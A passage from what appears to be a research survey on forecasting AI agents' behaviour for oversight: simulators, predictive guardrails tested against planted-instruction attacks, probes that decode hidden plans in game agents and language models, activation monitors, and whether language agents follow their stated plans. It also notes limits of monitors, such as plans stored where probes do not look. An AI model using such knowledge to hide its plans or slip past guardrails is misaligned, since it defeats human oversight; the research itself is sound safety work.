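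They also used a stricter test than the overall consistency ratio. They took the WebShop tasks that an agent based on Qwen3-8B had solved in the real shop, and replayed its simulated actions there. The replayed actions solved only 34.5% of these tasks, even though the world model got 79% of single steps exactly right. They then trained the world model to keep the next recorded action as likely after the simulated page as after the real one. This raised the success rate to 48.3%, while single-step accuracy barely changed. For GPT-5, the rate rose only from 73% to 74%. Even this test measures only whether the task succeeded, and an agent can succeed by a different route from the one the simulation predicted.

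A simulator can also be accurate for one agent and unreliable for another. Li and colleagues trained a model of ScienceWorld on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o, and its consistency ratio for the weaker GPT-4o-mini was 0.49. Training on the same number of runs from four different agents raised this to 0.81. Gao and colleagues found that a fixed model of ScienceWorld became less accurate as the agent's policy changed during training, while one they kept updating did not. An overseer who upgrades an agent therefore has to retest the simulator.

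Errors grow when a model works from its own predictions. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, accuracy on single steps doesn't guarantee reliability over many. *PatchWorld* (2026) tests world models written as executable code. The simpler version's word-overlap score fell from 0.56 at the first step to 0.40 at the fifth, even though the researchers supplied the real actions. In a forecast, the copy also has to choose the actions, so one wrong observation can lead it to act differently from the real agent. Information from the real environment helps a lot. When Li and colleagues started WebShop simulations with real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

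### Guardrails that look ahead

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's proposed action before the agent takes it. A reactive guardrail judges the action by what has happened so far, while a predictive one also estimates the action's consequences. The predictive guardrails below use a separate model to predict these consequences and, in some designs, the agent's later steps, rather than running a copy of the agent. This requires no access to the agent's policy, but the predicted steps may differ from what the agent would actually do.

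The designs differ in what they predict. *DreamGuard* (2026) compresses the run so far into a set of numbers, predicts how the proposed action will change them, and scores the immediate hazard and the accumulated risk. It then allows, holds or blocks the action.

The guardrail in *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) prompts a language model to describe in words both the next screen and the action's long-term effect on the task. In one example, an agent changes a computer's main Python version to get a project running, which seems harmless but breaks other services that depend on the old version. The guardrail checks both predictions against written safety rules. If the risk is too high, it sends the agent an explanation of the problem and prompts it for a new action and a revised plan. Chen and colleagues avoid simulating a long sequence of screens because the environment may change,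 or an attacker may insert instructions, at any point.

On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o followed the safety rules in 87% of runs without a guardrail, 93% with a reactive guardrail, HarmonyGuard, and 99% with SafePred. On WASP, which tests whether planted instructions can hijack a web agent, the figures were 54.8%, 92.9% and 97.6%, in the same order.

There is much less evidence on delayed harm. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, SafePred raised compliance from 93.2% to 100%, while HarmonyGuard left it at 93.2%. Those percentages would fit 41 and 44 out of 44 tasks, so the difference may be only three tasks. When Chen and colleagues asked the guardrails to label individual WASP actions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%.

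*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether looking ahead catches harm earlier. Its guardrail, VANGUARD, reads an unfinished run, writes a summary of what will probably happen next, and then judges whether the run is safe. Training rewarded summaries for matching the real continuation and for helping the guardrail reach the right verdict. Across four benchmarks, the average rate of successful attacks or other unsafe outcomes was 39.7% without a guardrail, 23.0% with six other defenses and 7.1% with VANGUARD.

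Another test limited how much of each run the guardrails could see. On three of the benchmarks, VANGUARD's average failure rate was 28.0% after a quarter of the run, 17.5% after half, 12.1% after three quarters and 7.2% with the full run. From the halfway point on, it beat the three other guardrail models in this test on every benchmark. After only a quarter, it did worse than one of them on LPS-Bench, a benchmark of long computer tasks, where it missed 49.8% of harmful runs and the other model missed 33.2%. Prediction therefore helped VANGUARD catch harm earlier, but only once it had seen enough of the run.

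Removing the written forecast raised the average failure rate on full runs from 7.2% to 12.3%. With a summary of what actually happened next, the rate was 5.2%, which suggests that even perfect foresight would have helped only slightly more on these benchmarks.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It compared agents with no predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction, and agents whose actions had to pass a predictive check. On office-style digital workflows, the compulsory check raised the safety scores of all four models tested by 3 to 10 points out of 100. But it used 6.31 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), and three of the four models completed less of their work. On household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe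 rose for one model and fell for the other three. Optional predictions lowered the safety scores of two models on the digital workflows. GPT-5.6 Terra asked for a prediction in only a quarter of those runs and never on the household tasks.

The forecasts were also weakest for later actions, where a predictive guardrail should be most useful. Zhao and colleagues asked models to predict whether a given later action would be risky, up to six actions ahead. Several models caught a much smaller share of the risky actions when predicting beyond the current one. Overall accuracy often stayed high because most actions are safe, so a model can score well by rarely flagging any as risky.

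Zhao and colleagues then replaced the guardrail's explanations with irrelevant text, and one model's safety score rose by another 3.5 points while its task completion fell by 10.5. They conclude that agents don't make faithful use of the predictions. However, the guardrail kept its original verdicts on whether actions were risky, so it could still block the right ones. When they also reversed the verdicts, the safety score reached 90.1, but task completion dropped to 13.7, and an agent that does so little has few chances to break a rule.

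Zhao and colleagues also replaced the learned model's predictions with real trials, running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checking the result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with the learned model. An exact forecast of one action was therefore no better than an approximate one, and violations still occurred later in the run. Zhao and colleagues did not let a copy of the agent continue after the proposed action, as Chung and colleagues had done for five moves in Sokoban, so they did not test whether a longer simulation would have revealed the later violations.

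## Finding plans inside networks that were not built to plan

Overseers can read a plan only if the agent produces one, and running a copy of the agent requires a good model of its surroundings. For many trained agents, they have neither. They may not need to ask developers to build explicit planners, because some networks learn to plan during ordinary model-free training, and researchers have found ways to decode those plans. DRC is the best-studied example. Researchers can use small probes to read its intended routes from its memory, and editing that memory changes the route it takes. Similar structures appear when researchers retrain the network from a different random start.

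A decoded plan can be better evidence of what an agent will do than a rollout. Thinker may learn to ignore its world model, and its rollouts would then reveal little about its next move. If a researcher edits a decoded plan and the agent acts differently, the researcher knows that the agent was using the plan. The same test would work on a rollout, but it is a standard step in decoding research.

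### An arrow on every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that DRC would store its plan square by square, as it does the board, and defined two labels for every square. One is the direction the agent will move when it next steps onto the square, and the other is the direction it will push when it next pushes a box off the square. Each label can be up, down, left, right or, if the agent won't do this again before the level ends, never.

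The correct labels are available only after the agent has finished playing, so the researchers recorded the agent playing 3,000 levels, worked out the labels afterward, and trained probes to predict them from the agent's activations at each step. They tested the probes on another 1,000 levels.

Each layer of their network has 32 activations per square. The simplest probe sees only the 32 numbers for the square in question. If *g* is this list of numbers and *w*ₖ is a list of learned weights for label *k*, the score for that label is

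$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and the probe chooses the label with the highest score. With five labels, that makes 160 weights. A probe this small can't solve a Sokoban level by itself, so if it predicts the agent's route, the network must have done most of the work.

The probes worked well. Across the four directions, their F1 scores were 0.91 to 0.93 for box pushes in the middle layer and 0.80 to 0.84 for the agent's steps in the last layer. A baseline probe given the square's contents instead of the activations scored zero for three of the directions and at most 0.31 for the fourth. When both kinds of probe covered a 3×3 patch of squares, the baseline scored 0.33 to 0.42 and the best activation probes scored 0.87 to 0.94.

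These baselines are weak, because neither gets the whole board as input or can compute much from it. The comparison shows that the network holds the information in a simple form, but not how much the probes would help a forecaster who was already good at Sokoban.

The decoded labels, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, though an arrow is occasionally missing. An overseer can read this picture without knowing anything about neural networks.

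### What happens during thinking time

DRC solves more levels when it has extra time before its first move. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, making a trained network wait six steps raised its solve rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones. It already solved 99.3% of ordinary levels, so it had little to gain on those.

To find out whether the agent uses this time to plan, Bush and colleagues held it still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra internal ticks, or passes through its layers. The probes predicted its later moves and box pushes better as the ticks went by, so the plan was improving before the agent acted.

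They also built levels with a trap. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two at 10 squares, and three at 14.

The decoded plans explain the delay. In examples with a 14-square corridor, the agent's first plan included the fatal push. Its planned path then grew backward from the far box, and when the path reached the corridor's entrance, the agent changed its plan and pushed the first box out of the way. An overseer who had read the plan at the start would have foreseen the mistake and could have prevented it by making the agent wait.

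In other levels, the researchers added a wall after the agent had started. In their examples, the agent replaced the blocked route with a new one over the next few steps, although it had no separate world model to update. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent adapted less consistently and sometimes kept to the longer route. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching for better ones. In those cases, a forecaster could read the plan to see that it had not changed, instead of wrongly assuming that the agent would take the best available route.

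### Editing the plan

To test whether the agent acts on the plan that the probes decode, Bush and colleagues wrote new labels into the network's memory. Each label has 32 probe weights, one for each activation at a square, so the researchers could add the weights for "never" or "right" to that square's activations.

The researchers used two sets of 200 levels, in which every level had a short route and a long one. Without any edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers added "never" to the squares along the short route and a direction to the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random numbers of a similar size.

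| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, random edit | Box takes the long route | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Middle | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Last | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Redirecting the agent worked 90–99% of the time, and redirecting a box worked 56–81% of the time. The random edits succeeded more often than one might expect, and their results varied widely, so the first-layer result for boxes is much less impressive than the last-layer one. Each set contained only 25 original designs, which the researchers rotated and reflected to make 200.

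Edits could also improve the agent's play. On another 200 corridor levels, the agent failed every time unless it had time to wait. Adding a single arrow at the corridor's entrance, or to the box beside it, let the agent solve levels without waiting. A decoded plan can therefore help an overseer correct a mistake as well as predict it.

### Where the agent will go, but not when

Bush and colleagues also tried to decode the plan as a list of moves. They trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes took a whole layer as input and had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the small ones, but they did barely better than probes given only the board.

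The network stores its plan by place, not by time. An arrow on a square shows the agent's direction of travel when it next visits that square, whether that visit is two moves away or forty. Suppose the agent is in the middle of a room. The square to its right has a right arrow because the agent will cross it on the way to the first box. The square above has an up arrow because the agent will come back through the room later, on the way to the second box. Both arrows are correct, but nothing in the map shows which to follow first. A forecaster who picks the wrong one will get the next move wrong, and probably the rest of the sequence.

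Each square can also hold only one arrow of each kind. If the agent is going to cross a square twice, the map doesn't show the second crossing until the first is over.

The same map is much better for forecasting some events. To predict whether the agent will enter a particular square, an overseer only needs the label for that square. When the small probe in the last layer predicted "never", it was right 98.3% of the time, compared with 82.8% for the baseline. That would be useful to someone who wants to keep a machine out of a restricted area and doesn't mind in which order it visits the rest of the floor, but less useful if they need to know whether it will enter the area in the next five seconds.

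### Reading the plan without probes

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* shows that the plan is visible without probes. The network has three layers of 32 channels each, and every channel is a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 as path channels, which hold the planned routes. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a strong activation on a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

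The network builds a route in several steps:

- **Starting.** Filters that detect boxes, targets and the agent activate nearby squares in the path channels.
- **Extending.** Small grids of weights, called plan extension kernels, pass the activation from one square to the next. Some extend routes forward from boxes and others backward from targets. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go on.
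- **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce activations of the opposite sign. These spread back along a failed route and erase its last few squares, which leaves room for an alternative.
- **Choosing.** When two directions compete for the same square, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker.

The researchers tested the pruning step by reversing the sign of the activations that should have erased a route. The neighboring part of the route then survived in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves. The figure was lower in the channels for imminent moves, at 48.9%, partly because negative activations have other functions there.

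They also tested how much the agent depends on path channels. At each step, they cleared what a channel had stored and recomputed it from the board, so the channel could still respond to the current position but couldn't carry a plan forward. Clearing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Part of that gap could come from the larger number of path channels, so the researchers also cleared a random 37 of them, which still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

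In a third test, they edited channels to make the agent take a different next move and measured how often this worked over 10,000 moves.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action | 98.9–99.7% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box plan, using probes | 82.5% |
| Agent plan, using probes | 20.7% |

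The near-perfect result for the next-action channels matters least for forecasting, because these channels hold only the move the agent is about to make. The score for agent path channels is lower because they affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Editing with probes was less reliable because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. These scores measure single moves, so they can't be compared with the whole-route percentages above.

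The channels also contain some information about timing. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels roughly 10 to 50. If two boxes will pass through the same square in different directions, the long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over. An overseer could therefore tell whether the agent will use a square soon or much later, but not on exactly which move.

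The same structures appeared in four more networks trained from different random starts. The researchers labeled these networks' channels automatically, using a method that had achieved an F1 score of 73.7% against their manual labels for box and agent channels. All five networks had short-term and long-term channels, averaging about 27 for box movements and 7 for the agent's. If a developer retrained such an agent, an overseer would probably not have to start the analysis over.

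This level of detail can reveal faults that are hard to find from behavior. The network chooses whichever route connects a box to a target first, without comparing route lengths, even though the reward function penalizes every step. That route is usually the shorter one, because the network builds routes one square at a time. By placing two partly built routes in the network's memory, the researchers made it choose a 13-square route over a 7-square one. This does little harm in Sokoban, but auditors of more powerful agents would want to know about any such difference between what training rewards and how the network has learned to choose.

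### A second look at the 2024 comparison

When Chung and colleagues gave a predictor DRC's hidden states, its action forecasts improved moderately, but its blue-square forecasts didn't improve. The decoding studies make it much more likely that the predictor couldn't read DRC's plan than that DRC had no useful plan. The predictor had to produce five moves in the right order, which is close to the task on which the larger probes did badly.

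The DRC agent in Chung and colleagues' comparison probably had a plan, though a rougher one than DRC agents that trained for longer. Chung and colleagues trained theirs for 25 million steps, while Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* studied one trained for 2 billion. But the planning structures develop early. Probes could already read much of the plan within the first 50 million steps, and the mechanism for choosing between routes was in place after 19 million.

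The blue-square result is harder to explain, because a probe that predicts whether the agent will enter a square performs almost the same task using only that square's activations. Perhaps the predictor had too few examples to learn which part of the network's memory corresponds to the blue square on the board. It may also have been unable to distinguish visits in the next five steps from later ones. A decoded map with separate short-term and long-term channels might ease both problems.

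The IMPALA agent may also have been mislabelled as "non-planning". Bush and colleagues trained a conventional image network of 24 blocks, with no memory and no repeated passes, and found preliminary evidence that it plans too. Probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's steps up to about the sixteenth, so the network may first work out where the boxes should go and then how the agent should move them. Editing these activations changed the agent's route. The network differs from the one in the 2024 comparison, but it's similar enough that the moderate gain from IMPALA's activations may have come from a plan nobody had looked for.

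### Planned words in language models

In Sokoban, a plan can be drawn on the board. A language model produces text one token at a time, and it may prepare for later words without writing down a plan. Researchers call this latent planning.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write text that leads up to the word (backward planning). Showing that a probe can predict a later word isn't enough. They give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, where a probe could predict many of the later numbers although the model has nothing to plan.

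The researchers tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should continue with "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". To see inside the models, they used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's computation as a small number of active features, each ideally tied to one concept. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3, features for "accountant" activated other features that made "an" more likely.

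Success depended on model size. When "an" was correct, the 14-billion-parameter model chose it more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Switching off the planning features made "an" less likely. When a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These mid-sized models seem to have the beginnings of the mechanism but don't activate it reliably.

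Longer plans were rare. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of couplets with a correct rhyme. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the expected rhyme and added those for a different one, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did, so the models had prepared the sound of the last word but not the rest of the line.

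Models may also differ in whether they plan the same text. Lindsey and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares the rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the second line of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same couplet to Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B. Gemma also produced the rhyme "habit", but the researchers call this improvisation because the features for that word had no influence until the model was about to write it.

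Gemma-2-2B did plan on some programming tasks. While sorting a list of pairs, it wrote a comma because it was planning to write a "1" later, which tells the program to sort by the second item. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test. It improvised on similar tasks, and sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next. So if an overseer finds no plan at one point in a text, the model may still be planning at another.

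In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where models hold a planned rhyme. They studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme 63% of the time at the most effective layer, but the test used only five pairs of couplets, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which continued to rely on the last word of the first line.

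All three models contained a readable signal at the line break, but only one used it there. An overseer who had only probes would have concluded that all three used it. The signal was also specific to rhyming. When Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text, those predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each word is. The rhymes were also about eight tokens away on average, so the difference comes from the task rather than the distance.

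### How much the original activations help a monitor

An overseer may not need a model's complete plan if a monitor can recognize bad behavior from the model's activations. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a monitor needs the activations from the run in which the behavior occurred.

They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one case at random in which the behavior occurred and one in which it didn't. The AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives the first case the higher score:

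$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big)$$

Here *s* is the monitor's score, *x*⁺ is a case with the behavior, and *x*⁻ is a case without it. A tie counts as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In one task, four language models read accounts of personal conflicts and judged whether the writer was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. The monitor had to decide whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. In the other task, a model reviewed a proposed code change that contained a planted instruction to accept it, and the monitor had to decide whether the instruction had changed the model's decision. The monitor was the same model with a small set of extra weights, which became active only after the model had answered.

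Oldfield and colleagues trained four monitors to predict what had happened in the original run. They trained one on activations from that run and the other three on activations from altered versions of the conversation. One version paraphrased the input, another kept the words but put the whole conversation into a single message, and the third kept the words and layout but added an instruction at the start.

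The original activations gave the best average results for every model on both tasks, but their lead over the strongest altered version was at most 0.014. On the personal conflicts, the original activations gave AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, the strongest altered versions 0.95 to 0.97, and the paraphrases 0.87 to 0.91. A much simpler score, based on how strongly the model had preferred its answer to the alternative, gave 0.92 to 0.96.

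A lead of 0.014 means the monitor ranks 14 more pairs correctly out of every 1,000. That's a small gain, though it matters more when few errors remain. If the weaker monitor misranked 50 of those 1,000 pairs, the better one would misrank 36.

The original activations often helped more in difficult cases, where paraphrasing the question changed whether the hint had made a difference. The simple preference score was much less reliable in these cases, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than in the others. In a separate test on Qwen3-14B, the original activations helped a monitor predict, before the model had seen a hint, whether the hint would change the model's answer. This is closer to forecasting than the main experiment, in which the monitor had to explain an answer the model had already given.

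All four monitors used activations, so the small gain means that activations from a similar run are nearly as good as the originals, not that activations are useless. Auditors could therefore replay a saved conversation later instead of storing every activation at the time. But the result weakens the idea that the original run contains a unique record of why the model acted. Oldfield and colleagues also cite other recent studies in which monitors with activations did not consistently do better than monitors with text alone. Their own tests involved a choice between two answers with no written reasoning, so the results may not apply to an agent that works on a task for hours.

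### The labor of decoding

Anyone can read the moves in MuZero's rollout as soon as the program runs, but researchers had to guess what DRC's plan would look like before they could decode it. The probes are small and take little compute to train, but the guess can easily be wrong. If Bush and colleagues had tried only the probes for future actions, they might have concluded that DRC had little or no plan. For the video game Breakout, they suggest probing for the bricks that the agent will remove with its next ten hits. There is no equally obvious set of things to probe for in an agent that runs an office or drives through a city.

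Inspecting every channel avoids the initial guess but takes more work, and some of the network still remains unexplained. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* leaves 21 of the 96 channels unlabeled and does not explain how the agent decides to leave one box partway and push another. A forecaster would need to know this to put the decoded routes in order.

In language models, the search is far larger. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and Nainani and colleagues used about 16,000 features in each. For a text of 100 tokens, that makes roughly 42 million combinations of layer, feature and token to test, although they report 4.2 million. They first narrowed the search to the 20,000 to 30,000 combinations that mattered for the next token, then tested related ones in groups. Hanna and Ameisen recommend having three terabytes of disk space for their experiments, which relied on existing transcoders.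 Few such transcoders exist for large open models. Probes and activation replacement, as used by Ma and Rui, require far fewer resources, but they work best when the researcher already knows which future word or property to look for.

Decoding has transferred well between networks that play on grids. Bush and colleagues found plans in versions of DRC with one layer and nine ticks, and with nine layers and one tick. They also report preliminary evidence from Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the player collects food while ghosts give chase. All these networks keep a set of activations for each square of the grid, so the researchers knew where to look. A network that controls a robot's joints may have no such layout, in which case its overseers would have to search whole layers at once.

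Even on grids, the DRC network trained on 10×10 boards failed on some larger ones because its planned routes faded before they were complete. The researchers multiplied certain weights by 1.2, which let the network solve one family of winding levels up to 25×25 instead of 15×15. Larger multipliers made the plans unstable on a 40×40 board.

Overseers who can inspect a grid-based agent's internals have little reason to require an explicit planner just to get a readable plan. The case for doing without one is much weaker for language models and robots, where researchers have so far decoded mostly short plans in narrow tasks, or would have to start almost from nothing. Decoding is also better at finding plans than at ruling them out. If a probe finds no plan to enter a restricted area, the agent may have no such plan, or may store it in a form nobody has thought to look for.

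## Whether language agents carry out the plans they write

Many language agents write a plan in plain English before they start work. An overseer can read it without the probes and guesswork needed to find an unwritten plan in a network's activations. For example, a coding agent might write that it will find the faulty file, write a test that shows the bug, fix the code and run the test again. The plan was an accurate forecast if the agent then takes these steps in this order.

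Skeptics distrust a language agent's plan because nothing makes the agent follow it. MuZero's planned rollout comes from the same search that picks its move, whereas a language agent's plan is text that the model reads, along with everything else, before it decides what to do next. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) describe such a plan as merely advisory in *From Plan to Action*. Skeptics therefore want software outside the model to make the agent follow its plan.

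### Why an early plan loses influence

Most language agents work in a loop that developers call ReAct, short for "reason and act". The model reads the task, the plan and a record of the work so far. It writes some reasoning and chooses one action, such as opening a file. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before choosing the next action.

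As an agent works, its plan makes up less and less of the text the model reads. Suppose the plan is 100 words long and each action adds 500 words of file contents and error messages. Leaving aside the task description, the plan is about 17% of the text after one action and 1% after twenty. Language models often make poor use of material from early in a long text, and the latest error message usually seems more relevant to the next action than a general plan does. The model may also have learned a way of working during training that differs from the plan.

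### Testing a standard plan for fixing software

Liu and colleagues measured how closely coding agents follow a plan that developers put in the agents' instructions. The agents had to fix real bugs reported on GitHub. The standard plan had four phases: navigate the code to find the bug, reproduce it with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests.

The study used one agent program, SWE-agent, with four language models. Each model attempted each of 528 issues ten times, for a total of 21,120 runs. Three of the ten attempts used the standard plan, and the rest used one each of seven other settings: no plan, a plan without reproduction, a plan without validation, a plan with extra runs of the project's existing tests, a plan with a final summary, a plan with patching before reproduction, and the standard plan with a reminder every five steps.

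A program labeled each action with the phase it belonged to. Two of the researchers labeled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the program's. The compliance score combines three fractions:

- **Coverage, *C*:** the share of the planned phases that appear at least once.
- **Order, *O*:** the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
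- **Fidelity, *F*:** the number of planned phases, divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls below 1 when the agent adds a kind of work that the plan doesn't mention.

The score is their geometric mean:

$$PC=(C\times O\times F)^{1/3}$$

In one published example, the agent wrote a test before it had looked through the code, then navigated, patched and validated. All four phases are present, so *C* is 1. Reproduction, patching and validation first appear in the planned order, but navigation comes too late, so *O* is 3/4. The agent added nothing, so *F* is 1:

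$$PC=(1\times 0.75\times 1)^{1/3}\approx 0.91$$

The score is lenient. An agent that navigates and patches but never runs a test has *C* = 0.5, *O* = 0.5 and *F* = 1, which gives 0.63 even though it skipped half the plan. The score also doesn't measure the quality of the work. A useless test counts as much as a good one, and the agent that scored 0.91 did not fix the fault.

### How compliance relates to success

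The models departed from the standard plan in different ways, and those that followed it more closely did not always do so on the issues they solved.

| Model | Typical departure from the plan | Compliance on solved issues, compared with unsolved ones |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Kept the planned order but added other work, such as running existing tests | Higher (p = 0.00001) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Left out or reordered phases more than the other models | Higher (p = 0.032) |
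| DeepSeek-V3 | Added almost nothing but often left out or reordered phases | Higher, but not significantly (p = 0.60) |
| GPT-5 mini | Often skipped reproduction, especially on easier issues | Lower, but not significantly (p = 0.285) |

These comparisons are hard to interpret because a low score for following the plan could mean that the agent skipped unnecessary steps. On easy issues, where the bug report often says where the fault is, GPT-5 mini tended to go straight from reading the code to patching it. It followed the plan more closely on hard issues, which it was also more likely to fail.

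Compliance was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of issues that the models are less likely to have seen in training. On these issues, the DeepSeek models mostly repeated navigation and patching and often never reached validation. This comparison used only 31 issues, all of which at least one model could solve with the standard plan.

Reminders test more directly whether plans fade. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, but it raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. If fading were the main reason agents depart from plans, the other three should have become more compliant too. Liu and colleagues think the reminders kept agents from drifting into irrelevant parts of the code. That could improve the work without changing which phases appear.

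### Following a plan without needing it

An agent's actions can match a plan that had little influence on them. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, Devstral-small still followed most of the standard workflow, and its success rate fell only slightly. It had probably learned that workflow in training. An overseer who saw how closely it matched the plan might wrongly conclude that it would follow a different plan just as closely.

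Changing the plan shows how much influence it has. When the new plan put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small often kept to its old order, and its order score on solved issues was 0.75, compared with 0.99 under the standard order with regular reminders. Still, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced faults less consistently when the plan left out that phase than when they had no plan at all, and they solved fewer issues as a result. They seem to have treated the omission as a reason to skip reproduction.

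The DeepSeek models depended more on the standard plan, even though they followed it less closely. Without it, they mostly navigated the code and patched it, and DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell sharply. DeepSeek-R1 was also sensitive to small changes in the plan's wording. When the plan asked for a summary at the end, the model wrote its commands in the wrong format on 413 of 497 issues, and many runs ended early. An overseer who edits a plan to make it safer would need to test for side effects like this.

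Following a plan strictly can also do harm. Without a plan, each model solved 11 to 34 issues that it had failed with the standard plan. Much of this was chance, since the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, but 4 to 16 issues per model remained after Liu and colleagues allowed for that. In these cases, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty test, which it then repeatedly tried to satisfy. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though Liu and colleagues warn that the model may have remembered the patch from its training data.

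### Plans that agents write themselves

The developers wrote the plans in those experiments, so the results mainly concern how well agents follow instructions. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that wrote their own plans. It used three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, on household tasks in ALFWorld, website tasks in Mind2Web and WebArena, and software faults in SWE-bench Verified.

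Each agent chose a type of plan and wrote the steps, then worked through an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in its context. A rule-based checker matched the steps to the agent's actions. It counted a plan as followed only if every checkable step appeared in the planned order, with extra actions allowed in between. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Benchmark | Plans kept, all lengths | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
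|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

The full range is 12% to 68%. In their abstract, Oota and colleagues give 22–45% for three benchmarks, omitting Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench Verified and the higher WebArena results. They attribute the higher results to shorter plans, but WebArena plans averaged five to seven steps, slightly more than Mind2Web plans. The agents also kept WebArena plans more often at each length in the table, so plan length can't explain the whole difference.

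Longer plans would fail more often under this test even if the agent were equally likely to follow every step. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 kept 37% of its plans with 4–5 steps, which implies about an 80% chance of following each step. At that rate, it would keep 23% of plans with 6–7 steps, close to the actual 21%. Gemma's rate fell from 50% to 5%, far below the 36% given by the same calculation. Gemma may have followed its longer plans less as it worked, or it may have written long plans mainly for tasks that were hard to plan.

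The percentages are also less certain than they look, because people often disagree about whether an agent followed its plan. Two people who judged 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71 of them, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). The checker's kappa was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other, so it is about as reliable as another human judge. Because agreement was low in all three comparisons, an overseer shouldn't put much weight on the checker's result for a single run.

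Writing a plan did little to improve performance either. DeepSeek-V4 solved 44% of ALFWorld tasks without a plan and 48% with one. On SWE-bench Verified, its success rate fell from 38% to 36%.

### Software that enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues then moved control of the plan from the model to a program called an executor. In the simplest version, the executor stores the plan as a list and gives the model one step at a time. The model chooses the actions for that step, but the executor controls which step comes next, which guarantees that the steps follow the plan's order.

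They built four executors, which had these success rates with DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld:

- **Predefined (56%).** The executor follows the original list without changing it.
- **Sequential (63%).** After each step, the model can rewrite the rest of the plan.
- **Hierarchical (84%).** A coordinator divides the task into subgoals and gives them to separate workers.
- **Search (92%).** The model writes up to four plans and tries each from a fresh start, and a judge picks the best attempt.

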